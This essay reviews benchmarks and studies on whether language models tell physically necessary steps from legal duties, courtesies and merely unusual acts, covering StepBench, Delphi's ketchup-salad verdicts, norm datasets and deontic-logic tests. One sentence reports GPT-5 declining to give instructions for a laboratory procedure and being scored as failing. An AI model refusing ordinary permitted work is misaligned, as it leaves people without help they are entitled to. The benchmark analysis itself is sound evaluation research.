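People found this hard to judge at first. In early trials, some annotators objected to every difference from the original, while others missed plain errors in fluent text. Their agreement was only 0.273, where 1 is perfect. Better training, more examples and a qualification test raised it to 0.593 for the three people who labelled the final 200 plans. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of these three on 83.0% of the plans. Chang and colleagues trained a smaller judge to imitate GPT-5 and used it for the published scores. It agreed with the majority on 80.5% of the plans, which is good enough to rank models over thousands of plans, but any single verdict could easily be wrong.

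GPT-5 scored 68.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1% and Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download, 46.0%. Models could also fail for reasons other than lack of knowledge. GPT-5 lost a point for declining to give instructions for a laboratory procedure, because a refusal counts as an unusable plan.

#### The thirty-day wait

In one example, which looks like a test of legal duty, the goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the original procedure, the seller notifies the co-owners through a notary and then waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 kept a waiting period in their plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan went from the notice to the transfer without one, which the judge marked as a critical failure.

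But the goal given to the models was to sell the share "by following the required legal procedure". A plan that skips the wait doesn't meet that goal, so the judge could identify the failure without treating the wait as a duty. If the goal had been only to sell the share, the judge would have had to work out whether a sale without the wait was possible, and the example doesn't show what it would have decided.

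The way Chang and colleagues prepared their data makes such wording likely. They told GPT-4.1 to remove opening steps that only gather resources and any step that doesn't directly contribute to the goal. GPT-4.1 then had to reword the goal until the remaining steps were the only natural way to reach it. It can therefore remove a legally required step because the goal doesn't need it, or keep the step because the new goal includes it. Either way, the test doesn't record that the law requires the step.

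Prohibitions are covered less well, because GPT-4.1 had to rewrite any step about what to avoid as something to do, or delete it. Many duties are prohibitions, such as the rule against selling wine to children. A list of positive actions can include an age check, but it can't easily include refusing the sale when the customer is 15.

Chang and colleagues fixed the number of steps to make the models' plans easier to compare, but this creates another difficulty. If the original has five steps and none is a legal check, a model that includes one has to merge or drop something else, and it may lose the point for that.

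These choices could affect how models behave as well as how they score. Chang and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts as a reward in training, which raised the scores of three small models by more than ten points each. They checked whether the training had harmed performance on 12 other benchmarks covering knowledge, chat, maths, code and logic, but a model that had started leaving out legal or courteous steps could have done just as well on all of them.

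### What StepBench deletes

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea of a critical failure but adds exercises that test different skills separately. The exercises use 6,885 wikiHow procedures with a median of four steps. In separate exercises, the model picks a missing step from four options, finds a step that belongs to another procedure, puts shuffled steps back in order, and writes a whole plan from the goal alone. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

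| Model | Missing step | Wrong step | Exact order | Plan without critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| Command A Reasoning | 43.9 | 60.5 | 51.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 43.6 | 58.4 | 49.6 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 53.6 |

The best model now writes a valid plan for 92.1% of these everyday goals. Its score for ordering steps is lower, at 63.0%, but that exercise accepts only the original order, even where two steps could be swapped. The 92.1% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 68.0% on *How2Everything*, where the procedures are longer and the model has to write a set number of steps. On 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, the share of valid plans was on average 16.2 percentage points lower across the models. Rahmani and colleagues leave open how much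 of this drop is due to memorised articles or to differences between the two collections.

Before running any of these tests, Rahmani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the procedures. They told it to decide whether each step was "STRICTLY required to accomplish the task" and to remove it if not. They say the deleted material included encouragements, asides and optional variations. This is reasonable for a test of planning, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to guess an aside.

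The trouble is that the instruction makes no exception for duties. As an invented example, take a guide for new cashiers in England on selling a bottle of wine:

1. Greet the customer.
2. Scan the bottle.
3. Ask for identification if the customer looks young.
4. Take the payment.
5. Hand over the bottle.
6. Thank the customer.

Read literally, the instruction removes steps 1, 3 and 6, because the sale can go through without a greeting, thanks or an age check, even though it is illegal if the customer is 16. The edited guide therefore loses a legal safeguard along with two courtesies, and readers can't tell from it that these were different kinds of step. GPT-4.1 may have read the instruction less literally and kept some legal steps because it took "required" to include what the law requires. In that case, the benchmark includes some legally required steps and omits others, with no consistent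 rule for which ones it includes.

The human check on the editing wouldn't have caught this. Three people compared 200 procedures before and after editing, and in 81.5% of cases a majority of them judged the result correct. But they were checking whether the edit had kept the necessary steps and removed the unnecessary ones, so they could have counted a deleted age check as a success.

The same gap affects the marking of whole plans. Rahmani and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the edited list as a procedure guaranteed to work, and to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible. If the list for selling wine omits the age check, a plan without the check would pass. A plan with the check would probably pass too, as a harmless extra, so a careful model and a careless one would get the same mark.

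Rahmani and colleagues have released the procedures from before and after editing. The size of the problem is still unknown, but anyone could measure it by comparing the two versions and counting how many of the deleted steps were legal duties or courtesies.

### Buying a loaf and getting one home

The wording of a goal can hide an obligation, even without any deletions. Suppose a shopper wants a loaf from a supermarket, and one tester writes the goal as "buy a loaf" while another writes "get a loaf home".

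| Step | Does "buy a loaf" fail without it? | Does "get a loaf home" fail without it? | Is it obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a basket | No | No | No |
| Taking the loaf off the shelf | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waiting in the queue | No | No | Yes |
| Paying | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carrying the loaf home | No | Yes | No |

Buying something means paying for it, so a model that knows what "buy" means can answer correctly without having learned that a shopper who doesn't pay wrongs the shop. The second wording removes this shortcut, because someone can also get the loaf home by stealing it. But it also makes "not essential" the correct answer, so a model that answers "essential" is marked wrong, even though that answer would be right about the shopper's duty.

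Under either wording of the goal, the shopper is obliged to queue, but queuing isn't essential because a shopper who pushes in still gets the bread. A test of essential steps therefore misses this duty, however carefully the tester words the goal.

The ambiguity of "need to" in everyday English makes the answers harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 whether statements such as "To grow a Magnolia Tree, you need to plant the seeds" were true. Many people would accept a statement of the same form, "To get a loaf home, you need to pay for it", presumably because they take "need to" to include obligations. A model that agrees may be interpreting the phrase the same way, or it may have mistaken a duty for a physical necessity.

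A defender of these tests could reply that ordinary goals come with an unspoken condition. Someone who asks how to get a loaf home wants to do it honestly, so paying is essential. This is a sensible way for an assistant to read a request, but using it to label steps puts paying in the same category as taking the loaf off the shelf. If the shopkeeper says the loaf is free today, the shopper can skip the payment but still has to pick up the loaf. A model that has learned only that both steps are "essential" has no basis for treating them differently.

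### Asking about need and duty separately

The repair is fairly simple. As in labelling, the tester writes the goal as a result, without words such as "buy", "legally" or "properly", and fixes the circumstances. For instance, Ana wants a loaf in her kitchen by six o'clock, the supermarket is in England and has tills, and nobody has offered her the loaf for free. Then there are two questions about each step:

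1. Could Ana get the loaf into her kitchen without this step?
2. If she left it out, would she break the law, wrong somebody or break a rule that the people there expect her to follow?

For paying, the correct answer to both questions is yes. A model that answers no to the first and yes to the second identifies the duty but treats it as a physical obstacle. One that answers yes and then no identifies that Ana can walk out with the loaf without paying, but not that she shouldn't. Asking only whether paying is "essential" can't distinguish these mistakes.

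The steps also need to cover every combination of answers. Taking the loaf off the shelf is necessary but not obligatory, paying at the till is obligatory but not necessary, and taking a basket is neither. It's easy to forget steps that are both, such as paying at a vending machine that releases the bread only after payment (assuming that Ana doesn't break it open). Without steps that are both, a model could do well on the second question by calling a step obligatory exactly when the goal doesn't need it, and it would be wrong only about steps that are neither, such as taking a basket.

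Testers could adapt existing material with little work. The 1,515 pairs from Wang and colleagues already have labels for need, so labellers would only have to add one for duty. But the wikiHow guides and crowdworkers' additions may contain few duties, so testers would probably have to write more. In StepBench, the editing model could mark unnecessary steps instead of deleting them, and people could then sort them into duties, courtesies and asides.

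When judging a whole plan, the judge needs to assess whether someone who followed it would breach a duty, as well as whether it contains a critical failure. The judge has to know which country the plan is for and be free to use outside knowledge, because the reference procedure may not mention the duty. The model under test should also be free to add steps. A judge trained only to find critical failures has not been trained to find breaches of duty, so people would first have to label a few hundred plans, including some that reach the goal but break the law.

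## Testing whether models tell wrong from merely unusual

Researchers have paid people to write down hundreds of thousands of everyday norms, so testers who need labels that mark duties might not have to write their own. But a collection of norms helps with scripts only if its labels distinguish what people have to do from what they usually do. Many of the labels in use don't, and a model trained on them can treat merely unusual behavior, such as eating an odd lunch, as wrong.

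### What collections of norms record

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *SOCIAL CHEMISTRY 101*, gathered 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday behaviour, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". They showed paid workers 104,000 one-sentence situations, most of them from Reddit forums and an advice column, and asked which basic social rules each one brought to mind.

Workers also marked whether each rule concerned morality, a social norm or something else, such as advice. They recorded whether they thought the action in the rule was legal and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. People feel no pressure about some actions they consider good or bad, and strong pressure about some they consider morally neutral.

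This is almost enough to describe an American tip, which is legal to withhold but awkward to refuse in front of others. However, the legality label applies to whatever action the rule mentions. In another of Forbes and colleagues' examples, "It is expected that you report a crime", a worker can mark reporting a crime as legal without recording whether it's illegal to keep quiet. Forbes and colleagues meant legality to reflect what people ought to do, but many legal actions are optional.

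None of the labels records how often people do something. Forbes and colleagues use the cultural pressure label to represent "descriptive norms", or what people are socially influenced to do, but many shoppers take a basket without feeling any pressure to. The collection could help a tester find steps that other people enforce, but it couldn't confirm that a step is customary.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) turned some of these rules into 12,000 short stories. Each story has one action that follows the rule and one that breaks it, and both achieve what the character wants. In one story, the rule is "It's expected to keep your pets on a leash", and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour or lets her off to run around, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian. Both actions tire out the dog, so a model can't find the right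 one by working out which is necessary for the goal.

But Emelin and colleagues label actions in the stories only as "normative" or "divergent". They drew on both the morality and the social-norm categories, so bullying somebody and not sharing one's tissues can get the same label. The story about James also leaves unclear whether using a leash is a legal duty or a courtesy, since that may depend on the town and the story doesn't name his.

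RoBERTa, an early language model, sorted 84% of the actions in these stories correctly without seeing the rule and 92% with it. It reached 99% when it also saw the background and the consequences, largely because the writers tended to give good behaviour a happy outcome. A model can learn that pattern without learning anything about rules, so these scores need careful interpretation.

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms that depend on the setting, people's roles and other circumstances. Annotators received a behaviour and a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and described when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is still checking in, but presumably okay from a patient rinsing after a filling. This format suits scripts well because it records the circumstances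 that cancel a rule, which plain lists of steps leave out.

The definitions of the three labels, however, combine duty with frequency:

| Label | What it says about rules | What it says about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Duty requires it | People very probably do it |
| Okay | It is permitted | People do it with moderate probability |
| Unexpected | It is forbidden, stigmatized or taboo | People very seldom do it |

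Annotators can label an action "expected" whether it is obligatory, like paying at the till, or customary, like taking a basket. They can also label an action "unexpected" whether it is wrong, like stealing a lemon, or merely unusual, like buying forty of them. Ziems and colleagues chose the language of expectation on purpose, to describe social life without laying down rules for it. That's reasonable for a robot that mainly has to avoid startling people, but someone deciding which steps may be skipped needs to know which are obligatory, and the labels don't record that.

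The entries are also fairly noisy. Other people who checked a sample judged 72.9% of the entries normative, and a majority found only about half fully correct. Some of this noise reflects differences in experience more than carelessness. For example, one annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, but another marked it as unexpected.

### Delphi and the ketchup salad

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an attempt to teach a model everyday morality from such judgments. A user described an act, and Delphi labeled it good, bad or discretionary and added a short comment such as "it's rude". Its training data included 1.7 million judgments from five collections, among them Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories.

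Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi 16 short descriptions that psychologists had written as examples of breaking social conventions. In one, a man at lunch puts ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People aged 18 to 40 had given these acts an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 wrong, including the ketchup. It labelled none of them discretionary, the natural answer, so it must have labelled the other five good.

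Fraser and colleagues concluded that Delphi couldn't distinguish morality from personal taste. Sixteen vignettes are a small sample, and Delphi's answers also varied with the wording of a question. Still, Delphi never chose "discretionary", and a system that had learned the difference should have done so at least once.

Delphi's training data suggest how this could have happened. The data came from five collections in which people had answered different questions. Some had judged whether an act met ordinary moral standards, some whether it followed a rule of thumb, and others whether an online post was offensive or lewd. To train one model on all of this, the developers converted most of the answers into the same few labels, so injuring someone and running a blender at dawn were both labeled "bad". The short comments preserved some of the difference, since "it's rude" is a milder complaint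 than "it's disgusting".

Merging explains why Delphi's label couldn't separate rudeness from cruelty, but it doesn't fully explain the mistake about the salad, which was neither rude nor cruel. The choice of situations may have contributed. Well over half of the situations in Social Chemistry 101 came from forums for confessions and quarrels or from an advice column. People write to these places when somebody may have behaved badly, and seldom to describe harmless oddities. If strange acts in the training data usually came with blame, a model could learn to treat strangeness itself as a sign of wrongdoing. Fraser and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suggested a different problem, that averaging people's answers hides minority views. That matters for divisive subjects such as abortion, but hardly for ketchup, where people mostly agree.

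Delphi's developers had little reason to notice the problem. Delphi separated bad acts from all others with 94.5% accuracy on test items from the same collections as its training data. Like the training data, those items included few harmless but unusual acts, so mistakes on such acts could hardly lower the score.

### Later models on similar vignettes

Most models of 2025 no longer made Delphi's mistake. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate how wrong the acts in 116 vignettes from the same set were, again from 0 to 4. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek gave the social-norm vignettes average ratings of about 0. Only Meta's models and xAI's Grok rated these acts at least as severely as people did. Their ratings could still be quite low, because people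 gave these acts low ratings too.

This is a clear improvement on 11 out of 16, but the test is easy in one respect. Kirgis's example of a social-norm vignette is someone who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one, which breaks no rule that anybody enforces. A model can rate it 0 just by checking whether the act has a victim, but that model might also give a 0 to someone who ignores the dress code at a funeral. There are signs that the models leaned this way. On average, they rated cruelty and unfairness more severely than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and "impure" acts less severely. The vignettes have also been public since 2015, so some models may have been trained on them, perhaps with the human ratings.

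Models can also be too lenient. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) tested models that process both pictures and text on scenes of moral violations, which the models frequently classified as acceptable or as outside morality. A low rating for the ketchup salad is therefore good evidence that a model tells wrong from unusual only if the same model gives a high rating to something that really is wrong.

Rewording a vignette is a good way to check whether a model responds to the act or to familiar phrases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) did this with 30 moral scenarios. In one, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, which the new version changes to "before buying food for their children". People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while that of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose slightly from 3.70 to 3.81. The model seems to have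 kept approving of paying debts even though the new circumstances changed what the person ought to do. GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards, and this is one striking example from the 30, but the method would work just as well on newer models.

No one seems to have published a test of the strongest models of late 2026 on the conventional vignettes. Recent studies come close but leave out cases such a test needs. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three open models with 871 people on situations from Social Chemistry 101, but excluded situations that involved no norm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used social-norm vignettes, but as a comparison when looking for moral concepts inside 14 models.

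In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations from the original vignettes was worse, leaving out the conventional violations. Reversing the order of the two options changed the resulting ranking of moral values, or whether there was a consistent ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's answers made four of the five appear to have a stable ranking, but for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's separate sets of answers. Wasson and colleagues took each answer from the model's first word, so the models might have been more consistent if allowed to reason first. Still, because averaging can hide inconsistent answers, an average wrongness of 0 for 16 odd acts is more convincing if the tester also reports the results for each act, asked in several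 ways.

The most direct evidence on whether models distinguish kinds of rule comes from small open models. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators rated how much each difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. The researchers then gave 14 models five example sentences followed by a new phrase and the words "is a matter of". Depending on the model, the annotators' choice was the most probable of the words for the five standards 81% to 92% of the time. Always answering "moral" would have scored about 43% if every pair with a standard counted equally.

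So even models with one to fourteen billion parameters can usually name the kind of standard at stake, although much the same components inside them produce moral and other verdicts. The cases were clear ones, because Liga and colleagues kept only pairs where at least four of the five annotators agreed on the general kind of standard. The five choices also didn't include law or "no rule at all", so a model asked about the ketchup salad in this format would have to pick a standard for it.

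### Predicting what people find appropriate

Other researchers have asked models how appropriate an act is, but not whether it's wrong. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of 37 behaviours in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 of the combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

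The models had to estimate the average rating for each combination. Strimling and colleagues then measured how far each model and each person was from the true average. People could give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates to make the comparison fairer.

| Model | Average error in points | People it beat | People it beat after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
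| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

An average error of less than one point on a ten-point scale is impressive, and these models are no longer recent. The percentages make the comparison with people look fairer than it is, because people gave their own ratings while the models guessed the group's average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with whistling on a bus, but knows that others do, would honestly give a high rating and be scored as less accurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are estimating a shared standard. That is partly true, but it would be better to ask people to predict the average too, as they also suggest.

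*Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects more generally to treating good predictions as moral competence. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, so nobody would call it good at maths. The objection is right about morality and law, where most people can be mistaken. It is weaker for social norms, which consist partly of what people expect of each other. If nearly everyone in a queue thinks pushing in is unacceptable, it is unacceptable in that queue, and a model that predicts their reaction has learned something about the rule itself.

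The errors suggest where models rely on descriptions in text. People rated reading in church 6.43, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people's ratings reflected reading hymns and prayers, while the models' predictions reflected reading a novel. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because couples in films and novels do it so often. GPT-5 didn't make the mistake about church, but when one model rated something too high, the others tended to as well. Taking the majority answer from several models would therefore leave many errors in place.

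### Why one scale isn't enough

Even a model that predicted all 555 averages perfectly might not distinguish between kinds of rule, because an act can get the same low rating for being odd, bad-mannered or wrong. The people in the study gave drinking water at a job interview 5.39 and running in one's own room 5.15. These ratings are almost the same, but the reasons for them probably differ, since an interviewer might conceivably object to the water, while running in one's own room usually bothers nobody.

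A toy formula shows why better predictions can't solve this. Suppose people start from 9 and take off points for how odd an act is and for how much others would be entitled to object:

rating = 9 − oddity − objection

If an act gets a 4, the two deductions add up to 5. Wearing a cape to the supermarket might lose 5 points for oddity and none for objection, while pushing into the queue might lose 1 for oddity and 4 for objection. Both acts get a 4, so predicting the rating more accurately won't show which deductions produced it. Real ratings surely don't follow such a simple rule, but any single number that combines several reasons has the same problem.

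Comparing an act's ratings across situations recovers some of the lost information. If the rating hardly changes from a bar to a church to a bus, the act's inappropriateness probably doesn't depend on a local custom. Fighting, unlike dancing, would presumably get low ratings nearly everywhere. But farting might also get low ratings in most places, and few people would call it immoral. A rating that varies between places also doesn't show whether the act breaks an enforced rule or just departs from a habit, because both can be local.

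The 555 combinations are also of limited use for studying scripts because all 37 behaviours are things people do, such as singing or chewing gum, rather than things they fail to do. A low rating for shouting in an elevator is little evidence that a model knows a shopper has to pay. The same scale could cover omissions, but "leaving without a basket" and "leaving without paying" would again each need more than one number. A tester could ask how unusual the omission is and, separately, whether anybody would be entitled to complain about it. Leaving without a basket might then score 4 for being unusual and 0 for complaints, while leaving without paying would score high on both.

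### Scoring when people dispute the line

A defender of Delphi could reply that the test assumes a clear line between moral and conventional rules, which scholars still dispute. If people don't draw the line consistently, it seems unfair to mark a model down for drawing it in the wrong place. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) instead describes people as using moralized language about some norms and not others. It leaves open whether there are also moral truths that every culture would have to recognise. On this view, an answer key that calls a rule "moral" partly reports how some community talks about that rule.

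The reply is a good reason not to mark models strictly on the difference between a moral rule and a social one. It doesn't excuse the verdict on the salad. The dispute concerns acts that break some rule or hurt somebody, and putting ketchup on one's own lunch does neither. Scoring can take account of this by being strict about whether an act breaks a rule at all and lenient about what to call the rule:

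| Act | Answers to accept | Answer to mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Putting ketchup on a Caesar salad | It's odd but breaks no rule | It's wrong |
| Pushing into a queue | It's rude, or it's unfair to the others | It's only unusual |
| Leaving a shop without paying | It's illegal, or it's morally wrong | It's only bad manners |
| Eating the family dog after a car has killed it | People disagree about it | Everybody agrees about it |

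The two kinds of mistake should also get separate scores. Suppose a model judges 100 acts and correctly identifies which ones break a rule, but calls 20 breaches of etiquette immoral. A single score would give it 80%, the same as a model that condemned 20 harmless but unusual acts. Yet the first model's answers would still be usable for deciding which steps of a script may be skipped.

The dog in the last row comes from Haidt's experiments, in which people disagreed about whether such acts were wrong. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi all five of Haidt's offensive but harmless stories, and it called every one wrong. According to *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 also consistently condemned harmless but taboo acts, although it often helped users who asked for help with them. Marking these verdicts as errors would mean siding with some of Haidt's participants against others. Testers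 could instead ask the model what share of people in a named group would object and score its answer against a survey, much as Strimling and colleagues did with averages.

Testers could also ask models for reasons, but they would have to tell graders what to look for. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults pairs of explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by a student and one by GPT-4. Some of the ten acts were moral violations and others were conventional ones. Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the explanations, and they preferred GPT-4's on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. The ratings didn't measure whether an explanation had identified the right kind of rule. Such raters might favor a fluent paragraph about respect for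 shared dining customs even if the act was only a matter of personal taste, such as a man's choice of salad dressing.

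## Testing whether models understand rules and the word "must"

Explanations are hard to grade, but testers can also check what a model infers from an obligation. If a shopper must pay, then the shopper is allowed to pay, whereas a habit of paying implies nothing about what shoppers are allowed to do. Logicians have studied such inferences in deontic logic since the 1950s, and several recent tests of language models draw on it.

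### What follows from an obligation

Write O(A) for "A is obligatory" and P(A) for "A is permitted". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, start from three standard relations:

- O(A) implies P(A). A shopper who must pay may pay.
- "Not O(A)" means the same as P(not A). A shopper who needn't take a basket may go without one.
- "Not P(A)" means the same as O(not A). A shopper who may not eat the grapes must leave them alone.

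Obligation also differs from necessity, because an obligatory act may not happen. Shoppers are obliged to pay, for example, but some steal. "Normally" doesn't imply that an act is permissible, or that it happened in a particular case. Drivers on some roads normally exceed the speed limit, but that doesn't make it permissible. Shoppers normally take baskets, but someone buying only two lemons may not have taken one.

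Most duties in a script depend on something else. A diner doesn't owe a restaurant for a meal it never served. Logicians write this as O(pay | served), or "pay, given that you were served". An ordinary "if" looks simpler, but it causes trouble once somebody ignores the duty, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed out in 1963. Here is a restaurant version of his puzzle, in which Dana has eaten:

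1. Dana ought to pay.
2. It ought to be that if Dana pays, she doesn't sign an IOU.
3. If Dana doesn't pay, she ought to sign an IOU.
4. Dana doesn't pay.

All four lines could be true of the same ordinary dinner, but the logic derives a contradiction from them. Lines 1 and 2 imply that Dana ought not to sign, while lines 3 and 4 imply that she ought to. Since whatever is obligatory is permitted, she both may and may not sign.

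The notation with a bar avoids this by comparing situations. O(A | B) means that A holds in the best situations where B holds. Among the situations where Dana has eaten, the best are those where she pays, and among those where she has eaten and won't pay, the best are those where she signs. So O(pay | served) and O(sign | served and not paying) can both be true. Signing is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is an obligation that arises because somebody has broken another one. John's dish-washing in the story given to SAM was much the same.

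The notation allows for exceptions too, because O(pay | served) doesn't imply O(pay | served and the meal is on the house). Habits also have exceptions, so a model can handle exceptions correctly without distinguishing duties from habits. A better test would be to ask what, if anything, a person has to put right after leaving out a step. A diner who doesn't pay still owes the restaurant money, while a shopper who doesn't take a basket has nothing to put right.

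### Getting from "must" to "may"

Ozeki and colleagues tested the simpler relations between obligation and permission, but not duties that arise from a breach. A model reads a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", and decides whether a conclusion follows, such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting". Most patterns come in a sensible version, an absurd one ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") and one with made-up words. A parallel set of epistemic problems concerns what is certain or possible instead of what is obligatory or permitted.

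The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three patterns when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Accepts "obligatory, so permitted" | Accepts "not permitted, so not obligatory" | Rejects "permitted, so obligatory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 82 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 87 | 70 |
| Phi-4 | 68 | 93 | 100 |

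The first two patterns are logically equivalent, so a consistent model would accept both equally often. GPT-4o accepted one every time and the other just over half the time. It did much better on the epistemic counterpart, inferring "possible" from "certain" in 92% of cases.

Some of these failures come from flaws in the benchmark. In one problem, the model must decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, because a choice implies that one could do otherwise, and many people would agree. But "can choose to" is only one of five phrases the benchmark uses for permission. If all five are equally common, it appears in about a fifth of the problems, so it can't explain all of the 43% that GPT-4o failed. The other phrases may also suggest a choice, since a customer told "you're allowed to pay" could reasonably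 wonder whether payment is optional.

The last column matters more for scripts. Four of the five models never concluded that something was obligatory because it was permitted, so they wouldn't argue that shoppers must take a basket just because they are allowed to. However, the problem includes the permission as a premise, so it doesn't test whether the model knows which acts are permitted.

The content of the problems also affected the answers, although logically it shouldn't. On the ten patterns that had both sensible and absurd versions, GPT-4o got about 94% of the sensible problems right and 77% of the absurd ones. Ozeki and colleagues list Phi-4 as an exception that did better on absurd content, but in their detailed results it scored 88% on sensible content and 77% on absurd content. People make the same kind of mistake. So a model may reason well about paying for lunch but worse about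 a duty that sounds strange, such as a rule in an unfamiliar country.

Reasoning about rules was not consistently easier or harder than reasoning about facts. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 84% on one-premise problems about rules (deontic) and 94% on those about facts (epistemic). On two-premise problems, it scored 78% for rules and 63% for facts.

The correct answer is sometimes debatable. Standard deontic logic accepts the step from "You must pay your taxes" to "You must pay your taxes or evade them", because "A" implies "A or B". Most people would hear the conclusion as permission to evade them. Ozeki and colleagues followed ordinary usage and counted accepting the inference as an error. GPT-4o rejected such inferences only 40% of the time, but rejected all of them when told to reason step by step. Ordinary usage is the better standard for scripts, since a shopper who hears "you must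 pay in cash or by card" needs to know that either will do.

In another problem, the premises are that wedding guests customarily bring a gift and that a certain person is not required to bring one, and the conclusion is that this person isn't invited. The answer key marks the inference as valid, but it would be valid only if "customary" meant "required", since an invited guest can be free to come without a gift. GPT-4o gave the answer in the key. Phi-4 and the smaller Llama correctly rejected the inference and were marked wrong.

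### When one word decides the answer

The word "must" can make a model call something an obligation even when it plainly isn't one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, started with two existing collections of sentences. They treated one as obligations because it describes people in roles, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. They treated the other as free of obligation because it describes everyday acts, such as putting extra protein powder in a daughter's shake. They used GPT-4 to write about 440 sentences of each type in several versions, including one with no keyword and one with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". For example, "I put extra protein powder" became "I ought to put extra protein powder".

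They then asked models whether each sentence was deontic. The table shows how often the answer was yes, as a percentage.

| Model | Everyday act, no keyword | Everyday act, keyword | Role, no keyword | Role, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 98 | 6 | 99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 96 | 23 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 86 | 6 | 93 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 88 | 39 | 97 |
| Gemma 9B | 1 | 89 | 90 | 100 |
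| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 54 | 98 | 100 |

The keyword affected GPT-4o's answers far more than the act did. The model missed nearly all the role duties without the keyword, and classed even the protein powder example as an obligation with it. Smaller models such as Gemma 9B recognised most of the role duties without the keyword. "Must" had the strongest effect on the everyday sentences, and "have to" the weakest.

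People also respond to the keyword, but less. Park and colleagues had 100 people rate how clearly sentences implied an obligation. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's rating rose more than three times as much, from 0.10 to 4.90. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, so the starting points may not be comparable, but that can't explain the much larger increase in GPT-4o's rating.

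Calling "I must play with the boy's cars" deontic is defensible, because the sentence uses the language of obligation even if nobody has a duty to play with toy cars. When Park and colleagues instead asked whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a keyword, but several other models still reacted to the keyword. This stricter question is also flawed, because hardly any real duty holds in all cases.

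The keyword "must" also made little difference when the models had to reason about a conflict. Each of 110 short scenarios described someone with an obligation who ran into an obstacle, such as a food bank volunteer whose family has an emergency. The models had to decide whether the person still had to comply, and adding "must" didn't consistently make them more likely to say yes. The bias may therefore affect how models label sentences more than how they reason about what to do.

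Park and colleagues reduced the bias by putting labelled examples in the prompt. On everyday sentences with a keyword, the average share of yes answers fell from 88% to 48% with one positive and one negative example, and to 41% with two of each. Telling the models to explain their reasoning as well lowered it to 28%. GPT-4o's share fell from 62% to 8%, but Qwen 7B's fell only from 94% to 47%. The models still recognised about 95% of the role duties. GPT-4o's initial 62% is well below the 98% in the table, so the size of the bias appears to depend on the set-up.

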